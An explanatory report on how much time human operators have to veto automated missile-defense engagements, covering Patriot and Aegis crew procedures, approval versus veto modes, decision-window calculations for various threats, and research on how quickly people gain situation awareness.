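# Engagement time windows and the human veto in missile defense

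## What is a human veto over a missile-defense engagement?

Air and missile defense systems detect aircraft, missiles, drones or artillery shells in flight and shoot them down. A system typically has a radar, computers that turn radar echoes into a picture of the sky, interceptor missiles or guns, and a control station with a small crew. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) report that at least 89 militaries operate such systems. They trace the way work is now divided between crew and computer to the arrival of supersonic aircraft and more advanced missiles, which left crews less time to react. After missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, the US Navy developed Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. The US Army's Patriot, which entered service in the 1980s, can do the same using missiles with a much longer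 range than Phalanx's gun.

Most of these systems still give a person some control over each engagement, which is the whole process of attacking one incoming object, from the decision to shoot to the intercept or miss. This control is either approval, which the system needs before it can fire, or a veto, which stops an engagement the system would otherwise carry out. In both cases, the person has to act within a decision window, which opens when the system has a usable track of the object and closes when it is too late for firing to work. Against fast weapons, this window can shrink to seconds.

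The question of whether a few seconds is enough time for a veto is part of a wider dispute over meaningful human control. The British organization Article 36 proposed this standard in 2013, and it requires human involvement in the use of force to be real and not only formal. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) treats it as an open question what makes control "meaningful" and how far a person may be from the act in distance or time.

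### One engagement, step by step

Patriot is a good example because the Army has published so much about how crews use it. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Army's December 2020 air and missile defense manual, *FM 3-01*, divides an engagement into a fixed sequence: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess.

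The battery's single radar sweeps one sector of the sky. A detection is only an echo of possible military interest. As the radar repeatedly detects the object, the computer links its positions into a track, which gives its speed, height and heading. The track appears on the crew's screens as a moving symbol. The crew work inside a closed shelter on a truck, so they see the object only as this symbol.

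Classification then determines what the object is, such as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile, and identification determines whose it is. For an aircraft, the evidence includes coded replies from its transponder, whether it keeps to an agreed route and altitude, and whether it seems to be attacking. Identification is briefer for ballistic missiles. Their flight path is so distinctive that the Army bases its rules of engagement for them (the orders that say when and against whom force may be used) on trajectory, and crews generally treat them as hostile. A wrong classification can therefore cause a wrong identification, because once the computer has labeled a false echo as a ballistic missile, crews have little reason to ask whose it is.

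Next, the computer estimates where and when the threat will land and assigns a launcher and a missile to it. The method of fire affects a person's chance to intervene. In the method the Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the battery fires one missile, the crew or the system checks the result, and the battery fires a second only if the first missed. When there is no time for that, the battery fires a salvo of two missiles almost at once, without pausing to check the first result.

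Authorization comes next, either from a person or from settings a person entered earlier. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an older Army handbook, the weapons control computer then sends a launch command to the chosen launcher by fiber-optic cable or radio. After launch, the radar acquires the missile, and a two-way data link connects the missile to the control station as it flies toward the target.

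A crew with such a link can still call off a missile in flight. A crew cannot call off a Stinger, a small missile fired from the shoulder or from a vehicle, because it guides itself after launch. Among the Army's fire control orders, "hold fire" requires a unit to stop firing and, if the equipment allows it, to keep missiles already in the air from intercepting. Its main use is to protect friendly and neutral aircraft. "Cease fire" ends the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight continue. A third order, "engage hold", exists only for Patriot and THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights. It prevents the system from automatically engaging one particular target, which makes it the nearest thing in the manual to a pure veto. However, the Army gives its main purpose as avoiding a redundant shot at a target already under attack, rather than saving a misidentified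 aircraft, which is the role of "hold fire".

### Who sits where, and who may say no

A Patriot battery takes about 90 soldiers to run, but the engagement happens in one truck, the engagement control station, with two consoles and room for two to four people. The tactical control officer checks the target against the rules of engagement and approves it. The tactical control assistant launches the missile. A third soldier handles communications with headquarters and the other batteries. Fort Sill Tribune's *MOS 14E* (2019), an Army article on training enlisted operators, describes the same split between the officer who authorizes and the soldier who fires. An instructor in the article notes that an 18-year-old can end up in charge of the weapon.

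The crew answers to the battalion, where a tactical director and an assistant in a second truck watch a panel that shows the status of every battery. Above them, a chain of commanders runs up to the area air defense commander, who sets the rules of engagement for air defense across the theater and usually also leads the joint air forces. Crews depend on this chain for information as well as permission. In *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, White interviewed Justyne Foster, a tactical control officer, who said that higher echelons were responsible for telling her crew what was and was not a threat.

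Authority to fire can be held at almost any level of command. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with air defense systems for more than 35 years, reported in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Air Force still held it for every Patriot shot. That restriction dated from 2003, when Patriots in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft. Under the 2020 manual, commanders may set different levels of authority for ballistic missiles, drones and aircraft, and every commander keeps the right of self-defense. For guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, the Army delegates the decision to the lowest level its rules allow, because those engagements leave no time for a series of phone calls.

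The chain of command is physically shorter on a warship than in a Patriot unit, where a lieutenant may need an answer from a headquarters in another country. The crew fight from the combat information center, a room deep in the ship that houses the radar displays and weapon controls. On a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis combat system, the captain holds the authority to release weapons and can delegate it to a tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the center. An anti-air warfare coordinator manages the air battle, an identification supervisor works out who each track belongs to, and a missile system supervisor operates the launch controls. The captain or the tactical action officer can order a shot or stop one, often from a few meters away.

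### Approval, veto and "the loop"

Hawley's report diagrams the Patriot decision cycle in four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. The scheme comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who used it to describe how people make decisions in combat. In the first stage, the radar detects and classifies the object, and humans add outside information and context. In the second, they assess whether the object is hostile and a valid target under the rules of engagement. The third stage is the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet preset criteria unless an operator halts it. In the last stage, the missile flies to its target, and the operator can still abort it in either mode.

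So a veto exists even in semi-automatic mode, though only after launch. The modes differ in what happens when the officer does nothing before the window closes, perhaps because he is confused or waiting for a reply from battalion. In semi-automatic mode no missile is launched, and if the track was a real attack, it gets through. In automatic mode the missile is launched, and if the track was a friendly aircraft, its crew may die. Automatic mode is therefore consent by default. This is appealing against ballistic missiles, whose engagement Hawley considers too complex and too short for direct human participation. It is dangerous in crowded airspace, where he found that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence it.

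CSIS describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous, with a human required only for the final launch decision. That is accurate for semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the launch requires no human action.

The choice between approval and veto also arises between a battery and its higher headquarters. Under what the Army calls centralized control, the battery must ask headquarters for permission before each engagement. Under decentralized control, headquarters monitors the battery and intervenes only by exception, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft. The two levels can differ, so a battery's own officer may have to authorize each shot while the battalion has only the chance to object.

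Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe these arrangements in terms of a control loop. For Hawley, humans are "in the loop" when they keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions, and "on the loop" when they set goals, monitor the system and intervene when necessary. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a similar definition of "on the loop", in which the operator oversees the weapon and can override it, and contrasts this with weapons "out of the loop", which need no human input. Writers apply these terms differently. Hawley counts Patriot in semi-automatic mode as in the loop because the operator must approve each shot, while Bode and Watts count it as on the loop because the operator only reacts to a target that the machine has picked. "Approval" and "veto" avoid this ambiguity because they depend on whether the weapon is designed to fire if nobody acts.

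### Five levels of human control

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, has proposed a finer scale, adapted from research on how people supervise machines. He developed it in *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey 2016) and summarized it for diplomats at the United Nations in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018).

| Level | Division of work | If the person does nothing | Label in Bode and Watts |
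|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | In the loop |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | No attack | In the loop |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | No attack | On the loop |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Attack goes ahead | On the loop |
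| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Attack goes ahead | Out of the loop |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 3 and its automatic mode to level 4. This report covers level 4, the time-restricted veto.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal, thinks level 2 could be acceptable, and rejects the other three. He argues that the short deadline in level 4 pushes people toward fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and favors whatever the computer has suggested. He cites Patriot as an example, blaming the demands of a fast veto for the loss of the two allied aircraft in Iraq. He also objects that an attack which goes ahead unless someone intervenes undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. That objection has less force in missile defense, where most proper targets are unmanned and the veto matters mainly when the system has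 made a mistake. How far his verdict applies to missile defense depends on how often the system makes mistakes and how well operators catch them.

Bode and Watts add that levels 3 and 4 can merge in practice. They argue that when an air defense system runs at machine speed, the required approval becomes in effect a veto with a time limit. This is persuasive about the quality of the judgment, since an officer who approves every target within seconds has hardly examined any of them. But the claim goes too far if taken literally, because when an officer freezes, the system holds fire at level 3 and shoots at level 4.

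### What a veto needs in order to change an outcome

An operator can formally hold a veto but have no real chance of using it. Sharkey's conditions for adequate control include awareness of the situation, active thought about the target, enough time for deliberation and a means of rapid abort. Bode and Watts also call for a means of abort, and they want operators to understand how the system chooses its targets and where it tends to go wrong. Neither list includes permission to use the veto, which is a separate requirement in a military chain of command. A usable veto therefore requires time, information, understanding, authority and a working means of stopping the shot.

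The time available for a veto has to cover noticing the problem, judging it and acting on it. Foster put the minimum for a Patriot crew's whole decision at 30 seconds.

The operator needs information that the computer's label does not already contain, such as a flight plan, a radio call or a track from another radar. Without it, the operator can only accept the label or guess that it is wrong.

To exercise a veto, an operator must understand the state of the weapon as well as the target. According to Hawley, in one of the 2003 shootdowns a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status because he wanted to be prepared. The batteries were in automatic mode, which he had forgotten or never knew, so his order caused a launch.

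Authority means that the person who spots the mistake may stop the shot without asking someone who can't be reached within the engagement window. An operator's doubt is of little use if only a distant headquarters may act on it, and a headquarters that knows the track is friendly still has to get its order to the crew in time.

How a human can stop a shot depends on the weapon and the order. After launch, "hold fire" can save an aircraft if the missile accepts an abort command, whereas "cease fire" lets the missile continue toward it. With a gun or a self-guiding missile, the human must veto the shot before it is fired.

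## How many seconds does an operator have against each kind of threat?

An operator may have no time to judge a long-range missile that is still climbing under power, and perhaps several minutes to judge the same missile once it is coasting through space. Other threats fall in between. The published figures are hard to compare because they measure different intervals. Time to impact runs from detection until the threat arrives. System reaction time is how long the machine needs between detecting a target and firing at it. The decision window is the time left for a person to decide.

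People easily confuse a missile's flight time with the time an operator has to decide whether to intercept it. In February 2024, the CBS program 60 Minutes asked Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, how long a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi militia would take to reach an American ship. According to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, he replied instead that a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot it down. Cooper had just said the missile travels at about 3,000 miles per hour. At that speed, a flight of 300 miles, the longest range the program mentioned, takes six minutes.

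### A formula for the last-chance shot

Suppose a threat flies straight at a ship at a constant speed v, and the ship's radar detects it at range Rd. The ship's interceptor has a minimum range, Rm, because it needs some distance to arm and steer, and because wreckage from a very close hit could still strike the ship. The threat takes (Rd − Rm)/v seconds to fly from Rd to Rm.

The interceptor has to reach Rm at the same moment as the threat. At a mean speed vi it needs Rm/vi seconds to get there, so it must leave the launcher that much earlier. The machine also uses some time, ts, to build a track, compute a firing solution and launch. Whatever remains is the decision window:

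W = (Rd − Rm)/v − Rm/vi − ts

If W is negative, even an instant decision comes too late. W is a best-case figure, because the formula assumes a single threat, a single shot at the last possible moment, and an operator who is already watching the right track and doesn't need anyone's permission.

### Missiles that come over the horizon

For a sea-skimmer, an anti-ship missile that flies a few meters above the water, the curve of the Earth sets the detection range. A radar cannot see past its horizon, whose distance in kilometers is

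d = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

where h1 is the height of the antenna and h2 the height of the missile, both in meters. If radar waves traveled in perfectly straight lines, the constant would be 3.57. Air normally bends them slightly downward, which adds about 15%.

A radar 20 m above the water has a horizon of about 27.6 km against a missile flying at 5 m. This example assumes a minimum intercept range of 2 km, a mean interceptor speed of 900 m/s and a machine time of 6 seconds. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 300 m/s, takes about 85 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 2 km mark. Subtracting 2 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 6 for the machine leaves the operator about 77 seconds. A missile at 900 m/s covers the same distance in 28 seconds, which leaves about 20. Tripling the missile's speed cuts its flight time by two thirds but the operator's window by nearly three quarters,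 because the 8 seconds for the machine and the interceptor stay the same.

Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, described a case with a shorter time window. They worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped design the Ship Self-Defense System for US Navy aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. Allowing for antenna height and the way radar energy travels over water, they put the effective horizon at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). A supersonic missile flying half a nautical mile per second covers that distance in 20 seconds. They wrote that manual decisions typically take 15 seconds, so "man-in-the-loop" processes could not work in this case. The system's requirements therefore included an automatic mode.

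The 20 seconds in the APL example are the time to impact, and the ship has to destroy the missile before it arrives. With the same minimum range, interceptor and machine time as before, the decision window is a little under 10 seconds. That is shorter than the 15 seconds needed, so the example's conclusion holds.

The 20-second example holds only for fast missiles. At the same 10-mile horizon, an operator has time for a 15-second decision against any missile slower than about 700 m/s, roughly twice the speed of sound. Against a missile at 300 m/s, the window is about 47 seconds. Both kinds exist: *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) cites intelligence reports of more than 100 existing and projected types of anti-ship cruise missile, with speeds from subsonic to supersonic. The example is a good argument for having an automatic mode available on a ship, but it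 doesn't describe sea-skimmers in general.

The radar horizon also varies with atmospheric conditions. The constant 4.12 assumes a standard atmosphere, and coastal air is often not standard. During a sea trial of the APL system, a layer of air near the surface trapped the radar beam and carried it far beyond the normal horizon. Echoes from several hundred miles away appeared on the display as if they were close by. Such conditions can extend a radar's range while making the missile harder to pick out, so a longer horizon does not always mean a longer engagement window.

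An operator who waits for the last possible shot also gives up the earlier ones. Prengaman and colleagues give the chance of defeating a threat as 1 − (1 − Pe)^M, where Pe is the chance that one engagement succeeds and M is the number of engagements. If each engagement works 80% of the time, one missile in five gets through a single engagement, and fewer than one in a hundred get through three. They judged that a ship typically needs room for three engagements, counting those by its guns and decoys as well as its missiles.

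If a crew wants two shots, with 3 seconds in between to see whether the first one worked, it has less time to decide. Against the 900 m/s missile in the 27.6 km example, it must launch the first interceptor while the missile is still about 13 km away, which cuts the window from 20 seconds to about 10. Against the 300 m/s missile, the window drops only from 77 seconds to 70. A crew facing the faster missile therefore loses its second shot if it deliberates for more than about 10 seconds, although it can still fire once until the 20 seconds run out.

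The time the computer needs to confirm a threat also varies. A new radar contact may be clutter or jamming, and it takes repeated detections to rule that out. The APL system scores each track based on how rarely its radar produces false tracks, then raises the score after each further detection and lowers it after each miss. A rotating search radar scans a given spot only once every few seconds, and a supersonic missile can cover several kilometers between scans. To save time, the system passes uncertain tracks to a fire-control radar, which updates much faster.

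The required score depends on what the system will do with the track. Under the limits that Prengaman and colleagues describe, a normal automatic missile launch at a false target should happen only one-hundredth as often as a false recommendation to the crew. (The actual rates are classified.) A crew in semi-automatic mode can therefore receive a recommendation before the system would have launched by itself, but the recommendation is based on weaker evidence.

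### What a six-second reaction time means

Bode and Watts define an air defense system's reaction time as the time it can take between detecting a target and engaging it in automatic mode. The times they collected are around 6 seconds for five short-range systems (the Crotale, Kashtan-M, Goalkeeper, Rapier FSC and Pantsir-S1) and 9 to 10 seconds for the S-400, a long-range Russian system. They ask whether a person can reasonably be expected to deliberate, and if necessary abort an attack, in that time.

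The six seconds are the system's reaction time, ts in the formula, not the time the crew has to decide. The formula subtracts ts from the time available, so a ship whose system reacted in 3 seconds instead of 6 would give its crew 3 more seconds to approve a shot.

Bode and Watts's question is still fair for automatic mode. The physical window is the same as in semi-automatic mode, but an automatic system normally launches near the start of it rather than waiting until the last useful moment to give the operator time to think. In the subsonic example above, an operator in semi-automatic mode has 77 seconds to approve the shot. In automatic mode, the operator has less than 6 seconds to veto it before launch, because the track appears on the screen only partway through the machine's reaction time. If the interceptor accepts an abort command, the operator has a little more time during its flight.

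The figures deserve limited trust. Bode and Watts drew on manufacturers' marketing, defense ministries, think tanks, databases and the trade press, and had not watched any of the systems being tested. They warn that sellers and governments may overstate or understate what a system can do, and they call their entries indicative. The S-400 figure comes from a trade website. It is also a little suspicious that five systems from four countries all react in about 6 seconds, which may reflect a common design goal or a round number chosen for marketing.

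Justin Bronk, an air power analyst, told Bode and Watts that manufacturers measure the advertised range of air defense systems against large, sluggish aircraft at medium to high altitude, and that range against low, agile targets is probably much shorter. Stated reaction times may also be too optimistic for such targets. Even a quick reaction does not guarantee a successful defense. According to media reports that Bode and Watts cite, Pantsir-S1 systems in Libya struggled against small, slow drones, which destroyed some of the systems.

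A rough estimate of machine time is often enough to work out a decision window, but errors in it matter more when the window is short. If the true machine time were 10 seconds instead of 6, the subsonic window would fall from 77 seconds to 73, which hardly matters. The supersonic window would fall from 20 seconds to 16, and the window in the APL example would fall from just under 10 seconds to less than 6.

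### Ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons

The best public figures for shorter-range ballistic missiles come from officers who recently had to shoot them down. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told 60 Minutes that his crew could see a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile when it was one to two minutes from impact, which gave him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do.

The gap between them is plausible at the lower end. Suppose the crew sees the missile 60 seconds before impact, traveling at Cooper's 3,000 miles per hour, and wants to hit it 20 km away with an interceptor averaging 1,000 m/s. The intercept has to happen 15 seconds before impact, the interceptor's flight takes 20 seconds, and the machine takes 6, which leaves the operator about 19 seconds. With two minutes' warning, the operator would have about 79 seconds, far more than Smith described. He may have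 been allowing for a second shot, or for the time needed to work out which ship the missile is heading for. Navy officers do not publish the details needed to settle this.

Another destroyer captain gave a similar number for a different interval. Nieberg (2024), in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, quotes Commander Jeremy Robertson, whose ship had engaged Houthi weapons 51 times. He said the process takes 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish". In that time his team had to establish whether the missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, and make sure no sailors were on the open deck, where a launch could injure them. If Robertson meant the phrase literally, the team had only part of that time to judge the target.

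On land, Patriot crews defending Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, faced Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews knew they would have about 120 seconds for the whole engagement, "to either succeed or fail" (Altman, 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*). He also said they had "only seconds" to make complex decisions, but did not say how many.

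The crews at Al Udeid were expecting an attack. Intelligence that morning had indicated one, most people had left the base, and headquarters had ordered the batteries to point north. When the missiles appeared, an operator in the control station had little doubt about what they were or who had sent them. The same 120 seconds would be much harder to use if an ambiguous track appeared on an ordinary day.

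When several missiles arrive at once, a crew has to divide the window among them. President Trump said Iran had warned that it would fire 14 missiles. If one crew had judged them one after another within the 120 seconds, it would have had less than 9 seconds for each, before subtracting any time for the machine or the interceptors. Two American batteries and Qatari crews actually shared the work. An officer can also approve a group of similar tracks at once, but then nobody has properly examined each one.

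Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The Houthi missiles are already at that threshold, since Cooper put their speed at about Mach 5. Newer hypersonic gliders and cruise missiles differ from ballistic missiles because they fly lower and can turn. A glider at an altitude of 30 km comes over the horizon of a radar 20 m above the sea when it is about 730 km away, which would allow eight minutes at 1,500 m/s. A ship's radar is likely to get a usable track much later. If it gets one at 150 km, with the same interceptor, intercept point and machine time as in the ballistic example, the window is about 60 seconds, or about 17 seconds if the glider flies twice as fast.

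These estimates assume a straight path at constant speed. A real glider slows as it descends into thicker air, which gives the operator some extra time. But if the glider is still turning, the computer cannot predict where it will land, and part of the window passes before the operator has a clear threat to judge.

### Aircraft, drones and mortar shells

Aircraft usually give more warning because they fly high. A radar 20 m up can see an aircraft at 10,000 m from about 430 km away, and at 250 m/s the aircraft needs almost half an hour to arrive. The difficulty is working out whose it is and what its pilot intends. In May 1987, as Bode and Watts recount, the crew of the frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi fighter for an hour, and the captain decided not to engage. The fighter then hit the ship with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had an hour to assess the aircraft,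 but much less time to respond to the missiles once it had fired.

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had less time with Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, soon after takeoff, and the crew, who mistook it for an Iranian fighter, decided to fire at 10:51. Pentagon investigators called this an extremely short decision window. The crew may have had more than the four minutes they used, but even four minutes is twelve times the window in the supersonic sea-skimmer example.

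An attack drone flying at 50 m/s, about the speed of a small propeller plane, leaves the operator almost six minutes if the radar detects it at 20 km. This assumes the same interceptor and machine time as in the sea-skimmer example. But small drones reflect little radar energy and may go unnoticed until they are close. If the radar detects the drone at 5 km, the operator has about 52 seconds, so a slow drone detected late can leave less time than a cruise missile detected at the horizon.

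A drone may also be a warning that a missile will follow. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, told 60 Minutes that his ships would detect a surveillance drone and then face a cruise or ballistic missile 5 or 10 minutes later. His staff concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to improve their aim.

The distance to the launcher limits how long an operator has against rockets and mortar shells. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at an angle θ over a distance R stays in the air for √(2R tan θ/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From 4 km away, that is about 29 seconds at 45 degrees and about 38 seconds at 60 degrees.

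Suppose a radar picks up the 45-degree shell 5 seconds after firing and a gun has to destroy it 1 km out. The shell needs 5 seconds to cover the last kilometer, the gun's rounds need about 1 second to reach it, and the machine needs another 6. That leaves about 12 seconds, which an operator could use to check that no friendly helicopter is in the line of fire. The operator has little reason to use them for identification, since a mortar shell coming down on a base is hardly ever a case of mistaken identity.

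### Intercontinental missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides the flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute.

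The only deployed US defense of the mainland against ICBMs intercepts them in midcourse. That phase is long enough to give operators minutes to decide, though the interceptors' flight takes up much of it. The harder problem is telling the warhead from decoys and debris.

An operator has almost no spare time in the boost phase. The report models two North Korean missiles. For the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15, sensors would detect the launch after about 45 seconds and produce a firing solution at about 65 seconds. To protect every American city, including those in Alaska, an interceptor would have to hit the missile within about 260 seconds of launch. The solid-fueled Hwasong-18 burns faster. Sensors would detect it after about 30 seconds and produce a firing solution at 45 seconds, and an interceptor would have to hit it within about 145 seconds of launch to protect Boston.

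That leaves 195 seconds of interceptor flight against the first missile and 100 against the second. The interceptors need all of that time because they have to start from outside the reach of North Korean defenses. The panel therefore assumes that they launch as soon as a firing solution exists, with zero decision time. Even then, no safe position would let an interceptor with a top speed of 5 km/s reach a Hwasong-18 fired at Boston from the most likely launch areas.

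The panel also calculates that allowing 30 seconds for a decision cuts the reach of a 5 km/s interceptor by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15 and 135 km against the Hwasong-18, or around 4 km for every second of delay. With interceptors in orbit, a pause requires a larger fleet, because each interceptor guards a circle below it and the area of that circle shrinks faster than its radius.

| Attack | Orbiting interceptors, no decision time | With 30 seconds to decide |
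|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Giving the operator time to decide, instead of assuming zero decision time, requires a larger fleet, and the increase depends on the missile. For the slower-burning Hwasong-15, allowing 30 seconds for a decision increases the required fleet by 25% against a single missile and by about 38% against ten. For the Hwasong-18, the same delay more than doubles the fleet. A defense that did not protect Alaska could hit a Hwasong-15 heading for Los Angeles as late as 285 seconds after launch, and could use some of the extra 25 seconds for a decision.

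These numbers have changed with the missiles. The society's 2003 study of boost-phase defense assumed a liquid-fueled missile that burned for 240 seconds. The Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, which makes it easier to intercept than the missile the study assumed. The Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds.

The 30 seconds also give the defense time to identify the rocket, which 45 seconds into its flight might be carrying a satellite or flying a test. *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 conference talk on the space-based interceptors planned for the American missile shield of that name, estimates that a defense would usually need another 30 seconds or more to determine that a solid-fueled rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory. At 45 seconds, neither a person nor a computer would have a basis for approving the shot.

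### The figures by clock

In this table, "calculated" marks results that depend on the assumptions given above.

| Threat or system | Time | Clock | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimmer at 300 m/s, 27.6 km horizon | About 77 s | Decision window | Calculated |
| Sea-skimmer at 900 m/s, 27.6 km horizon | About 20 s | Decision window | Calculated |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer, 18.5 km horizon | 20 s | Time to impact | Prengaman and colleagues |
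| The same missile | Just under 10 s | Decision window | Calculated |
| Five short-range defense systems | About 6 s | System reaction time | Bode and Watts |
| S-400 | 9–10 s | System reaction time | Bode and Watts |
| Iran Air 655, taken for a fighter | About 4 min | Radar contact to decision to fire | Bode and Watts |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile, USS Mason | 1–2 min | Time to impact | Rev |
| The same missile | 9–15 s | Decision window | Rev |
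| Anti-ship ballistic missile, USS Carney | 9–20 s | Crew's whole response, "start to finish" | Nieberg |
| Ballistic missiles at Al Udeid | About 120 s | Whole engagement | Altman |
| Hypersonic glider at 1,500 m/s, tracked at 150 km | About 60 s | Decision window | Calculated |
| Attack drone at 50 m/s, detected at 5 km | About 52 s | Decision window | Calculated |
| Mortar shell from 4 km | About 29 s | Firing to impact | Calculated |
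| The same shell | About 12 s | Decision window | Calculated |
| Liquid-fueled ICBM in boost phase | 195 s | Firing solution to latest intercept; decision window assumed to be zero | American Physical Society |
| Solid-fueled ICBM in boost phase | 100 s | Firing solution to latest intercept; decision window assumed to be zero | American Physical Society |
| ICBM in midcourse | 20–30 min | Length of the flight phase | American Physical Society |

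## How long does a person need to check a machine's choice of target?

An operator waiting for a light to come on can press a button in well under a second. Choosing among known responses, such as firing if a track meets a rule and holding if it does not, takes a few seconds. A veto depends on judging whether the computer has misclassified the track, which takes longer because the operator has to find evidence that the computer did not use and weigh it against the label on the screen.

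Research on automated cars shows that people can take the controls several seconds before they understand the situation. A driver may be reading when the car asks him to take over. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, describe a simulator experiment in which drivers looked up about 0.5 seconds after this request, put their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked their mirrors after about 3. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* reports an experiment in which drivers were given back control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. According to Lu and colleagues, they needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

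People also differ widely in how long they take. EE World, a trade publication, reports that drivers under no pressure in another experiment took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. A time limit set at the average would be too short for many of them.

### How understanding grows with viewing time

Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane highway, seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a top-down view of the road and marked whether each one was slower than, faster than, or the same speed as their own car.

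Three seconds was enough for participants to remember which lanes the cars were in. Their counts of the cars improved until about 7 seconds, and their placement of the cars until about 12. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest clip, so the experiment found no point where they leveled off. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can watch how each one moves. The speed differences were also small, at most 2.5 m/s. A car going 1.25 m/s faster than the viewer gains less than 4 m in 3 seconds, but 25 m in 20 seconds.

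Participants were poor judges of whether they had enough time. Those who said they had too little did not do significantly worse than those who said they had enough. If the same is true of missile crews, an operator's feeling of certainty after five seconds is weak evidence that he has understood the situation.

In a 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a five-second legal minimum for human decisions. ARI cites Lu's study and a Canadian one to argue that people cannot build even minimal awareness of a situation in less than roughly 3 seconds, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about 7 seconds.

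The 7-second threshold holds for the number of cars, but not for their positions or speeds. Lu's results do not show that 3 seconds is a minimum. The closest evidence for that figure is a pilot test in which seven people pressed a key once they felt ready to take over. The shortest time was 3 seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general figure because the time a driver needs depends so much on how complex the traffic is.

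### From a highway to a radar screen

A missile crew's task is easier than Lu's in one respect, because the console shows a track's speed and height as numbers and the operator doesn't have to work them out by watching.

In other respects the crew's task is harder than the one in Lu's experiment. Psychologists often divide awareness of a situation into perceiving the objects, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. The experiment mostly measured perception, with relative speed as a partial measure of projection. Participants did not have to work out whose cars these were or what the drivers intended, but a crew needs that kind of comprehension to spot a misclassified aircraft. The cars also never changed lanes or speed, and the participants were alert and knew a test was coming. Lu and colleagues therefore think that even real drivers may need more time than the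 experiment found.

The participants were young people at an engineering university, who had above-average spatial skills but only a few years of driving experience. A trained crew would probably read its own display faster than these participants read the road. Even within this sample, the more frequent drivers judged distances and speeds better.

Training may help less with the unusual cases for which a veto exists. Lu and colleagues cite an older experiment in which radiologists detected 98% of obvious cancers and 74% of subtle ones when they had unlimited time to study an X-ray. When they saw it for only a quarter of a second, detection fell to 70% for obvious cancers and 30% for subtle ones. An airliner that the computer has labeled as a missile is more like the subtle cancer, since it has already passed the computer's tests for a threat.

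The driving study is good evidence that people grasp where things are before they grasp how they are moving, but it doesn't show how many seconds a Patriot crew needs. The most relevant numbers come from practitioners. APL engineers gave 15 seconds for a typical manual decision, and Foster gave 30 seconds as the minimum for a Patriot crew. Neither figure comes from a controlled experiment, but both are well above ARI's thresholds.

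### Friend or enemy

ARI's Canadian source is *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011). Bryant and Smith ran two experiments, each with 24 volunteers, mostly students and staff of a defense research center. Participants played an infantry soldier at a checkpoint and had to shoot enemies but not friends. Bryant and Smith did not analyze response times because they could not tell when a participant had first noticed a target. Their study therefore cannot support a minimum decision time of 3, 5 or 7 seconds.

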